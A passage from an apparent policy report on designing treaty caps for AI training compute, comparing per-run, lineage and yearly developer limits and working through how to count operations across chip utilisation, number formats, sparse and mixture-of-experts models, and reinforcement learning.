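A yearly budget of 2 × 10^24 per developer would allow two of these models, which together use 1.8 × 10^24, and leave 2 × 10^23 for other work. The third would have to wait until January or be much smaller. But without a per-run cap, the same budget would let the developer put 1.9 × 10^24 into one model, almost twice what that cap would allow. A treaty with only a yearly budget would therefore slow this developer down but let it build a stronger model.

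A calendar-year cap can also miss a run that crosses the end of the year. A run from July to the following June could use 4 × 10^24 operations, with only half counted in each year. A rolling limit, which covers any twelve consecutive months, would catch that run but not one of 6 × 10^24 operations spread evenly over three years.

A yearly total would be the easiest for inspectors to check, because chip records show all the work the chips did, whatever its purpose. For the example project, the total would include the rollouts, the grader, the synthetic data, the abandoned branches and the recomputation, and would come to 1.93 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer could make one such model a year within the budget, with 7 × 10^22 FLOP left over. The teacher's own training, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would count only if the same developer had done it in the same year. If the treaty came into force on 1 January,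 a teacher that the developer finished training the previous December would not count.

### Experiments and abandoned branches

Experiments rarely matter under a per-run cap, because most are small runs that fall well below the limit. But their combined compute can be the largest item in a developer's yearly budget.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on R&D compute with the cost of the final runs that produced their released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

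| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research and development compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs mostly by converting each model's training compute into dollars. They assumed chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and ran at 15 to 35 per cent of their peak rate in pre-training. They matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later, because companies pay for the compute some months before a release.

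The OpenAI figure rests on weaker evidence than the other two. Epoch AI took the spending from press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. It also had to guess how much research spending OpenAI had spread over later years. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research on them.

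These are also shares of spending. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of operations than of spending. If the shares were the same for operations, a developer whose only final run took 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP would use between 4 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP on research and development in total. To stay within a limit of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have to cut its other computing until the final run made up nearly half of the total, about twice MiniMax's share.

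The compute used per run and a developer's total compute can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

It is less clear how much a yearly budget would slow progress. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of those methods had each taken less than about 10^21 FLOP to develop. A budget of 2 × 10^24 FLOP has room for two thousand projects of that size, so it would barely limit early research. It would limit larger tests more, since twenty tests of 10^23 FLOP each would use it up. Developers need larger tests because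 many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. Scher notes that no public evidence settles how far a shortage of compute holds back research at the leading companies. Like the draft treaty, the regime in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, restricts some research directly.

Proposals also differ on whether abandoned work should count towards a model's own total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches, because the final model does not explicitly include any information from them. Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* for counting all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system. They warn that developers could otherwise keep large parts of a project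 out of the count. They accept that some research serves many models and that nobody can assign it precisely to one.

The Forum's argument is weakest when a developer trains several versions of a model and releases only the best. If it trains five versions with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, it uses 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP but would declare only 9 × 10^23 under the Forum's rule. The European Commission's reasoning on discarded synthetic data applies here, since the developer needed all five versions to find the best one. The gain from choosing is probably small if the versions differ only by chance, and larger if each one tests a different method.

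The draft treaty may already cover this case. Its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings. An inspector could treat the five versions as one run of 4.5 × 10^24, while the developer would call them five legal runs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar question about interrupted runs. They point out that training runs routinely fail partway and restart from an earlier saved copy, and they ask whether the repeated work should count twice. If a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP fails and the developer has to repeat a tenth of it, the total is 9.0 × 10^23 without the repeated work and 9.9 × 10^23 with it, which leaves almost no room under the cap. A yearly budget for each developer avoids these disputes, because every operation counts against the budget and nobody has to decide which model benefited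 from it.

The Frontier Model Forum also proposes that, if several variants of one foundation model each exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. The developer could choose by test scores or by its own overall judgement. The Forum argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and add little information. Casper and colleagues agree that it may be impractical to apply the same requirements to many similar models. They suggest regulating developers or model families instead, and want an itemised report that auditors can check.

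The best-variant rule makes sense for safety assessments but would weaken a cap. The variant with the best test scores may not be the one with the most compute, so a variant above the limit could go unreported. Under a yearly budget, reporting one variant from the family of ten would leave out the 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the other nine. A treaty could require a safety assessment of the best variant and a compute figure for all of them, since adding up operations takes far less work than testing models.

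### Who counts as one developer

A budget for each developer gives companies a reason to split up. If four subsidiaries each train one of the four models, each uses 9 × 10^23, less than half the budget of 2 × 10^24. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention "closely related groups of entities" as a possible target for regulation, but a treaty would need to define how closely related they must be. It could treat companies as one developer if the same people control them, or decide what their chips do and who receives the finished weights.

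Casper and colleagues define a developer as the entity that creates a model, and one developer can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. This stops partners from dividing up a project and passing half-trained open weights from one to the next, but it does not cover companies that cooperate without a formal agreement. A lineage cap would still apply to the finished model, whoever had trained it.

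Joint projects need a rule for how much compute counts against each developer's budget. Suppose two companies, each with a budget of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, train one model together using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If each company counts half, or 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, both stay within budget. If each company counts the full amount, both exceed their budgets, and anyone who adds their totals will count the same compute twice. An equal split lets the companies train a larger model than either could alone, but a separate cap on each model, set below 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would still prohibit it.

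Developers often don't own the chips they use. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained its models in data centres that Microsoft owned. MiniMax rented all the compute it used for research and development. Inspectors would therefore need rental records from cloud companies as well as the developers' accounts.

A training budget would need accounts that separate research from serving customers, and these may not exist in a useful form. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic says that it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan reports from the company's financial statements that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That share also covers free users and internal use, so it does not show how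 much went to research and would be too rough for enforcing a budget.

A cap on each developer would not limit the total across all developers, even if the treaty defined "developer" well. Fifty developers, each allowed 2 × 10^24 operations a year, could together perform 10^26, and each new developer would add to that total. A treaty could instead give each country a yearly total to divide among its developers, so that splitting a company in two would not increase its country's allowance.

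### Combining the units

A treaty can combine units to cover cases that a cap on any one of them would miss. The table below uses a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run or lineage, the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training runs, and a budget of 2 × 10^24 FLOP per developer per calendar year.

| Case | Per-run cap | Lineage cap | Yearly budget | Lineage cap and yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
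| Four unrelated models of 9 × 10^23 in one year | Legal | Legal | Breach | Breach |
| One model of 9 × 10^23, then two further runs of 9 × 10^22 in the same year | Legal | Breach | Legal | Breach |
| One run of 1.9 × 10^24 in one year | Breach | Breach | Legal | Breach |
| One run of 6 × 10^24 spread evenly over three years | Breach | Breach | Legal | Breach |

A per-run cap is worth keeping alongside a lineage cap of the same size. The per-run cap is redundant in principle, because a lineage always includes the latest run, but inspectors can enforce it from one site's records even if they cannot establish where the starting weights came from.

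Another option is to limit the share of a developer's compute that goes to research on making models more capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the American government could do this by requiring companies to use minimum shares of their compute for outside customers and for safety research. A minimum of 100 per cent for customers would pause the research. Any lower minimum would let the research grow as the company's total compute grew. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If the share for this research stayed constant, spending on it would also roughly triple.

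A lineage cap and a yearly budget can count different operations. The lineage cap is a proxy for what one model can do, so it can reasonably leave out experiments that never affected that model's weights or training data. The yearly budget limits the developer's total effort, so it should include them. The developer that trained five versions to release one would also exceed the yearly budget, since its 4.5 × 10^24 operations are more than twice the limit.

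## Counting operations: precision, sparsity and chip utilisation

A lineage cap and a yearly budget both depend on a count of operations that several governments will accept. No instrument measures this count directly, so developers and inspectors must estimate it from the chips or from the model.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak rate of each chip × utilisation

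Suppose a developer runs 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the most they could perform in that time is 2.57 × 10^24. They will do much less, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just over the example cap, while at 30 per cent it is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under it.

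Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. Over that range, the same chips could have performed from 5.1 × 10^23 to 1.54 × 10^24 operations in the month, so an inspector who knows only the number of chips and the dates can't tell whether the developer broke the cap. A treaty could avoid this problem by counting all chips as if they ran at full capacity. This is easier to check and gives an upper bound for any single job, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes of a customer's total compute.

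The European Commission had to guess utilisation in its worked examples. For one model, whose developer had disclosed 370,000 hours of H100 use, it assumed 50 per cent and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30 per cent, the estimate would have been about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Both figures are well above the 10^23 threshold that the Commission was illustrating, so the guess did not affect whether the model exceeded it.

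Using the wrong peak rate can also distort the total, because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the developer in the example used 8-bit numbers throughout and still reached 40 per cent of the peak, its total would be 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP. At 30 per cent, it would be 1.54 × 10^24. The utilisation figure must be a percentage of the same peak rate that is used in the formula. A chip working at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak is at only 20 per cent of its 8-bit peak, so a developer that multiplied the 16-bit peak by 20 per cent would count only half its operations.

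### Counting from the model

The architecture method uses the formula from the first section, 6 × P × D. For the example project's pre-training it gives 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take the 1,000 chips about 26 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A developer can repeat the calculation for each stage of training, but can't use chip records to separate two kinds of work that share the same chips.

Experts disagree about which method regulators should prefer. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method because it is simple, works with any training technique, and does not require developers to reveal their models' designs or the size of their training data. The Frontier Model Forum considers the architecture method more precise and often preferable. It would accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. The standard formula exceeds that limit for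 Llama 3.1 because leaving out attention lowers the count by more than 6 per cent.

A treaty also has to define what counts as one operation. The formula counts each multiply-accumulate (a multiplication and the addition that follows it) as two operations, as do recent papers such as *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026), on training sparse networks. But *Spartan* (2022), also on sparse networks, warns that some researchers use multiply-accumulate counts and FLOP counts interchangeably. If a treaty limited "operations" without defining them, a developer could count each multiply-accumulate as one. The example project's cumulative total under the EU's definition would then fall from 1.43 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^23, and the project would be legal.

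### What utilisation measures

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates so that regulators can compare them. The comparison is useful only if the two estimates are independent, which depends on where the utilisation figure comes from.

Developers usually quote model FLOP utilisation. They take the number of tokens the cluster processes each second, multiply it by 6P to get the operations the model needs, and divide by the cluster's peak rate:

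Model utilisation = (6 × P × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak rate)

If an inspector puts this utilisation figure into the hardware formula, the number of chips and the peak rate cancel out and the result is 6 × P × D again. The two estimates will agree even if the developer has understated the size of its model. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as counters on the chips or a test in which inspectors time the developer's code on a few machines.

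Counters on the chips measure what is often called hardware FLOP utilisation, which covers every operation the chips perform, while model utilisation covers only those the model strictly requires. Much of the difference comes from recomputation, which adds a second forward pass of 2 × P × D operations and so raises the total from 6 × P × D to 8 × P × D.

For the example project's pre-training, a model utilisation of 40 per cent would then correspond to a hardware utilisation of 53 per cent. An inspector using the first figure would get 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP and one using the second would get 1.2 × 10^24, so they would disagree about whether the run was legal even though both had measured correctly.

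The Frontier Model Forum, like the Commission, excludes recomputation from the count because it only replaces information the developer could have stored and does not make the model more capable. Counting it would also be unfair to developers whose chips have little memory, since they need more recomputation. Two developers could train identical models and only one would break the cap. However, if recomputation is excluded, inspectors working from chip counters would have to take the developer's word for how much of the work was recomputation. A treaty could limit the deduction for recomputation to a third of the 6PD count, which is the most that repeating every forward pass once would add.

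### Number formats

Computers store each number in a neural network with a fixed number of bits, usually 32, 16, 8 or 4. Halving the bits makes the numbers less precise but roughly doubles a chip's peak rate of arithmetic. Treaty drafters can choose among three conventions for comparing these formats.

The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts the higher of the raw number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. Its definition of FLOP doesn't include a conversion formula, but the obvious reading is that operations are weighted by bit length, so a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones.

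The third convention weights every operation by its length in bits. American export controls and the draft treaty both rate chips this way, using a measure called total processing performance. An H100 scores 15,840 on both 16-bit numbers (990 × 16) and 8-bit numbers (1,980 × 8). No treaty or law discussed here applies this measure to training runs, but a drafter could do so by treating 16 bits as the standard length.

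The table applies the three conventions to the example project's 9.3 × 10^23 weight-updating operations, assuming the developer performed all of them in one format.

| Format | Every operation equal | Higher of 16-bit equivalent and raw count | Weighted by bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 9.3 × 10^23 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| 8-bit | 9.3 × 10^23 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 4.7 × 10^23 |
| 16-bit | 9.3 × 10^23 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 9.3 × 10^23 |
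| 32-bit | 9.3 × 10^23 | 1.86 × 10^24 | 1.86 × 10^24 |

Weighting operations by bit length measures how much of a chip's capacity a developer used. The 1,000-chip month would count as 1.03 × 10^24 operations in any format, as long as utilisation stayed at 40 per cent and the peak rate doubled each time the bit length halved. If all operations count equally, the same month comes to 5.1 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit, 1.03 × 10^24 in 16-bit and 2.05 × 10^24 in 8-bit. It would come to 4.1 × 10^24 in 4-bit on a newer chip that supports that format.

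A cap meant to limit capability has to account for how much performance a model loses when its developer trains it with shorter numbers. If the loss is small, weighting operations by bit length would let a developer perform four times as many in 4-bit as in 16-bit and get a much stronger model.

Recent evidence suggests that the loss is small. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion parameters that the company trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format. By the standard formula, the training run used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is close to the example cap. The model's prediction error stayed close to that of an 8-bit version throughout training, and the model did about as well on practical tests.

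*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a much larger Nvidia model, compares 4-bit and 16-bit training more directly. At three points during the 4-bit run, the developers copied the model, switched the copy to 16-bit numbers and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The copies finished with a training loss 0.03 to 0.34 per cent lower than the 4-bit run's. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law implies that about 7 per cent more compute could close even the largest gap. This estimate is rough because the law comes from older models, and a model trained in 16-bit from the start might have been further ahead. But 7 per cent is far below the 75 per cent discount that weighting by bit length would give.

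It is less clear whether 4-bit training works as well in other settings. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several recipes on medium-sized models but leaves open whether its conclusions apply to larger production runs or to post-training.

Equal counting is therefore the best of the three for a cap on capability. The draft treaty's rule gives the same result as equal counting for every format of 16 bits or fewer, which covers most large training runs today. It is stricter only on 32-bit training. Erben and colleagues report that 32-bit models perform only marginally better than 16-bit ones trained with the same number of operations, so the stricter count would be hard to justify on grounds of capability.

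### Runs that mix formats

If operations count equally at every precision, the number format doesn't affect the architecture method. For the hardware method, the inspector still needs to know the format to choose a peak rate, and a developer's description of a run as "4-bit" or "8-bit" may not be enough to identify the right one.

*Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes training at a scale of 671 billion parameters on chips of the H100's generation, which have no 4-bit arithmetic. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used 4-bit numbers to store intermediate results and send them between chips. Speed rose by 12.5 per cent, from 1,157 to 1,302 tokens per chip per second. An inspector who took "4-bit training" to mean that the chips calculated at twice their 8-bit peak rate would have badly overestimated the number of operations.

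*HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes a model in which only about three quarters of the parameters in use at any step were in layers that ran in 4-bit. The researchers also emulated the format, so the chips did none of the multiplications in native 4-bit arithmetic. A treaty should therefore define precision by the format of the numbers the chip multiplies, not the format in which the developer stores them.

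When a run mixes formats, the peak rate should be averaged by the time spent in each. If a developer performs 80 per cent of its operations in 8-bit and 20 per cent in 16-bit on H100s, with the same utilisation in both, the average peak is 1,650 trillion operations a second. Using the 8-bit rate for the whole run would overstate the total by 20 per cent, and using the 16-bit rate would understate it by 40 per cent. Where several jobs share a chip and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues suggest using the rate for the shortest format, which errs towards a higher count.

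Counting is harder for very short formats such as BitNet's 1-bit weights, which let additions replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the training formula for such a model could fall from 6 × P × D to as little as 0.16 × P × D. The example project's pre-training would then count as only 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and a developer could do about 37 times as much training under the same cap. But Erben and colleagues derived the figure from the energy each operation uses, not the number of operations, and it conflicts with their own advice to count operations equally at every precision. A cap should count each addition as one operation. It should also count integer arithmetic, as California's law does.

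### Sparse models

Some models save work by not using all their parameters. In structured sparsity, the developer sets weights to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. Nvidia's 2:4 pattern sets two weights in every group of four to zero, which lets the chip skip half the multiplications. Manufacturers often advertise a peak rate twice as high for sparse calculations. If an inspector used that rate for a run without sparsity, the 1,000-chip month would come to 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.03 × 10^24. The draft treaty avoids this mistake by specifying the non-sparse rate for measuring chips.

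*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) counts sparse training in two ways. "Sparse FLOPs" include only operations on non-zero weights, while "dense FLOPs" are the operations needed to train a model of the same shape with no zeros. The paper reports both because real systems often don't achieve the full speed-up from sparsity, and the chips multiply by zero anyway. For a model with 50 billion non-zero weights, trained on 3 trillion tokens, the sparse count is 9.0 × 10^23 FLOPs. The dense count is 1.8 × 10^24 if half of all the weights are zero, and 9.0 × 10^24 if nine tenths are.

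Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero weights. This makes sense for a cap meant to limit capability, since multiplying by zero doesn't help the model learn. But the saving can differ from the share of zeros, because some weights are used in more calculations than others. In one test in *Spartan*, an image model with 80 per cent of its weights set to zero still needed about 28 per cent of the original operations. The pattern of zeros may also change during training. In *AC/DC on a Budget*, choosing which weights to use next requires extra calculations over all the eligible weights, which the paper includes in its training compute. A developer claiming a reduction for sparsity should have to show a layer-by-layer count that includes any such calculations.

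### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model with 16 billion parameters, of which only 2.8 billion are active for each token. The estimate for training it on a trillion tokens is about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP if only active parameters are counted and 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP if all of them are.

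The Frontier Model Forum's guidance and the study by Erben and colleagues both support counting the operations actually performed, which for mixture-of-experts models means counting active parameters. The Commission's guidelines define P in the formula 6 × P × D as the *total* number of parameters. This is correct there because the formula applies only to dense models, where every parameter is active. A treaty that copied the formula without limiting it to dense models would overstate Instella-MoE's training compute almost sixfold.

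Counting only active parameters has a drawback, because extra experts can make a model more capable while adding almost nothing to its training compute. Instella-MoE scored higher on average than OLMo-3-7B, a dense model that uses about two and a half times as many parameters per token. The two models were trained on different data, so the design can't explain the whole difference. If the example project's developer built a model with 300 billion parameters but kept 50 billion active, its pre-training would still count as 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting all 300 billion would give 5.4 × 10^24, but most of those operations would never have happened and no chip record could confirm them. Governments worried about the added capability would do better to lower the cap or limit total parameters separately than to count every parameter.

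When a developer trains only part of a model, the frozen parameters still take part in the forward pass and usually carry the error backwards, but the computer does not calculate corrections for them. Each frozen parameter therefore requires about four operations per token instead of six.

### When the two estimates disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the hardware and architecture methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart. Even with the average gap, a training run could fall under a cap of 10^24 operations by one method (8 × 10^23) and over it by the other (1.12 × 10^24).

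They propose resolving the difference by taking the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 1.18 times the lower estimate, and the higher estimate is about 1.18 times the mean. However, the annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean, which is always slightly lower when the estimates differ. Suppose the estimates are 8.5 × 10^23 and 1.19 × 10^24. The geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^24 and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^23, so this small inconsistency would decide whether the run was legal.

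Either mean would be a poor rule for a cap. The two estimates often differ because they measure different things. For example, chip records may include recomputation that the formula leaves out, and an average of the two then measures neither. Averaging also gives developers a reason to report low figures. A developer that reported 30 per cent utilisation instead of a true 40 per cent would lower the geometric mean by 13 per cent. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* treats reducing such gaming as one of the main aims of an accounting standard. It would be safer to use the higher estimate until the developer explains the gap.

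The study's exemption for operations that make up less than 20 per cent of the total has a similar weakness. Erben and colleagues chose the figure by rounding up the 18 per cent error that remains after taking the geometric mean. Unless the regulator asked for details, a developer could report 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP and leave out almost 2.5 × 10^23 more. In the example project, the reinforcement-learning updates, rollouts and grader passes come to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 13 per cent of the 1.03 × 10^24 total. The developer could therefore leave out the whole reinforcement-learning stage and bring the project under the cap. A cap could still excuse developers from tracking small items in detail if it added a generous flat amount to the count for them.

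### Charging uncertainty to the developer

Applying the cap to the top of an estimate's error range, as suggested earlier for the Commission's 30 per cent margin, charges the uncertainty to the developer:

Charged compute = estimate × (1 + error margin)

The margin would depend on the developer's evidence. It might be the full 30 per cent for a rough calculation from chip-hours, and 5 per cent for a count that inspectors had checked against logs and code.

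| Error margin | Largest estimate allowed under the cap | Charge for the example project |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^23 | 1.21 × 10^24 |
| 10% | 9.1 × 10^23 | 1.02 × 10^24 |
| 5% | 9.5 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^23 |

The example project would be legal only if its developer could get the margin below about 7.5 per cent. The developer could pay for better records or train a slightly smaller model.

Inspectors need a default value for missing information. If a developer could not document its utilisation, they could assume 60 per cent, the top of the usual range. The 1,000-chip month, at a true utilisation of 30 per cent, would then count as 1.54 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the correct figure. This would penalise developers that lose their logs by accident, but a low default would give developers an incentive to lose them deliberately.

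Keeping good records should be practical for a cluster of 1,000 chips. Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the whole cluster because, with 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour and separate logs for every chip become unwieldy. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 1,000 would have a failure about once every two days.

Some of the uncertainty in a compute estimate disappears once training begins. The Commission allows a wide margin partly because providers may have to estimate their compute in advance. An inspector at a capped run could take the developer's plan and replace the planned number of tokens with the number processed so far. The developer would have to stop once the counted total reached the cap, even if the run was unfinished.

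## Counting reinforcement learning and the models that grade it

Chip records show how many operations a cluster performed, but applying a cap on training also requires knowing what the operations were for. Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to classify, because developers use most of its compute to run models and only a small part to change their weights.

### One step of reinforcement learning

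A reinforcement-learning run repeats the cycle of rollouts, scores and weight updates many times. Before each update, the developer discards rollouts that did not finish in time or that the model can't learn from. If every attempt at a task fails, for example, the model can't learn which one to imitate because none scores better than the others.

Only the updates change the model's weights. Generating and scoring rollouts are technically inference, but they are done only to train the model. In the example project, generation uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP, grading another 5 × 10^22 and the updates 3 × 10^22, so a rule that counts only updates would capture 23 per cent of the stage's compute. Some methods also run a frozen earlier copy of the model over the text to keep the new version from drifting too far. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025)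 puts this optional pass at 2P FLOP per token, the same as a rollout, so running it on the 100 billion training tokens would add 10^22 FLOP.

The balance depends on what share of its rollouts the developer discards. The table assumes that the example project always trains on 100 billion tokens of rollouts, so it has to generate more as it discards a larger share.

| Share of rollouts kept | Tokens generated | Rollouts and grading | Updates | Total | Updates as share of total |
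|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 billion | 2 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^22 | 60% |
| Half | 200 billion | 4 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^22 | 7 × 10^22 | 43% |
| One fifth (example project) | 500 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 23% |
| One tenth | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 13% |
| One fiftieth | 5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^22 | 1.03 × 10^24 | 3% |

A developer that kept one rollout in fifty would exceed the cap in reinforcement learning alone, but a rule that counts only updates would count just 3 × 10^22 for this stage. Under a rule that counts everything in the stage, pre-training and reinforcement learning together stay under 10^24 only if the developer keeps at least 29 per cent of its rollouts.

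### How large reinforcement learning has become

A few years ago these distinctions hardly affected a model's total. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 per cent of its pre-training compute. The R1 reasoning models, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, were the first well-documented sign that this was changing. Erben and colleagues cite an outside estimate that about 20 per cent of R1's compute went to post-training. For R1-Zero, a related model, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent.

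Epoch AI also reported in 2025 that compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. That pace multiplies compute by at least 250 in a year, so it could last only until reinforcement learning took up most of a developer's budget.

Measured by chip time, at least one developer may have reached that point. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training a model for coding and reasoning on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. The company then used about 10,500 chips of the same type for around four weeks of reinforcement learning, which produced more than 100 million rollouts. The reinforcement learning took roughly 2.2 times as much chip time as pre-training.

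The share of operations is probably much smaller. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. If its rollouts averaged 50,000 tokens (an assumption) and Reflection AI trained on all of them, generation and updates would come to about 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 28 per cent of pre-training. Chips generate text inefficiently because they must keep loading the model's weights from memory, which *SortedRL* (2026) identifies as the main limit on speed. An inspector who applied Beam's average pre-training utilisation of 18 per cent to the reinforcement-learning chips would get 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times the estimate from tokens. Inspectors should therefore count this stage from tokens wherever they can and use chip time only as a check.

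Most of the chip time goes to generation. Developers who separate the two jobs give more hardware to rollouts than to updates:

| Model | Hardware for updates | Hardware for rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 2 nodes | 7 nodes |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 8 nodes | 20 nodes |
| Instella-MoE | 8 chips | 16 chips |
| Beam, largest configuration | 1,920 chips | 8,576 chips |

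The Olmo figures come from *Olmo 3* (2025), which also reports that the chips updating the larger model spent 75 per cent of their time waiting for rollouts. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a paper on training models to operate a computer, describes the same pattern in runs of about 23,000 and 61,000 chip-hours.

Other developers still use very little reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 chip-hours for the released model, of which the final reinforcement-learning run took 763, or 1.4 per cent. These figures exclude tests, retries and discarded runs.

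*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and predicted the second half well. The curve implies that gains from reinforcement learning eventually level off. Findings differ on how much of a training budget should go to reinforcement learning. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the share should grow with the total budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) used a simplified mathematical model and found that the best share rises and then falls, with pre-training always taking the largest share. Neither result establishes how a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would divide its compute, so a treaty needs a rule that works whether reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent of the total or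 70 per cent.

### The two-question test

Erben and colleagues offer the most developed test for deciding which operations belong in the count. For any doubtful technique, they ask:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does the computation create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

If either answer is yes, the computation counts. The aim is to include work tied to one model's training and exclude work whose results could serve many models, such as preparing a standard dataset.

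The first case for the two-question test is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero searched through possible continuations, running its neural network on many future positions. The search chose better moves than the network alone, and the developers trained the network to predict those choices. Searching took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the result took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the updates to the network would have missed 99.8 per cent of the compute. The two-question test counts the search, because the positions and moves reflected what the network could do at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different one.

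The second case is Tülu 405B, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI tuned to give answers people prefer. The developers collected prompts and had Tülu and a pool of other models answer them. Another capable model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, rated the answers, and the developers paired good answers with bad ones. They then calculated how likely the starting version of Tülu was to produce each answer, and trained the model to favour the good ones.

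Erben and colleagues consider the prompts, answers, ratings and pairs reusable because another developer could train a different model on them, so the count excludes the computation used to produce them. It includes only the training itself and the calculation of Tülu's own probabilities, which took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about five orders of magnitude less than the model's pre-training took, although average test performance rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

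### Whether "reusable" is a sound dividing line

Erben and colleagues have a fair reason for leaving reusable material out of the count. They do not want a rule that treats a company that generates a dataset differently from one that buys the same dataset. It is also hard to say how much of the compute used to generate a dataset should count toward each model trained on it.

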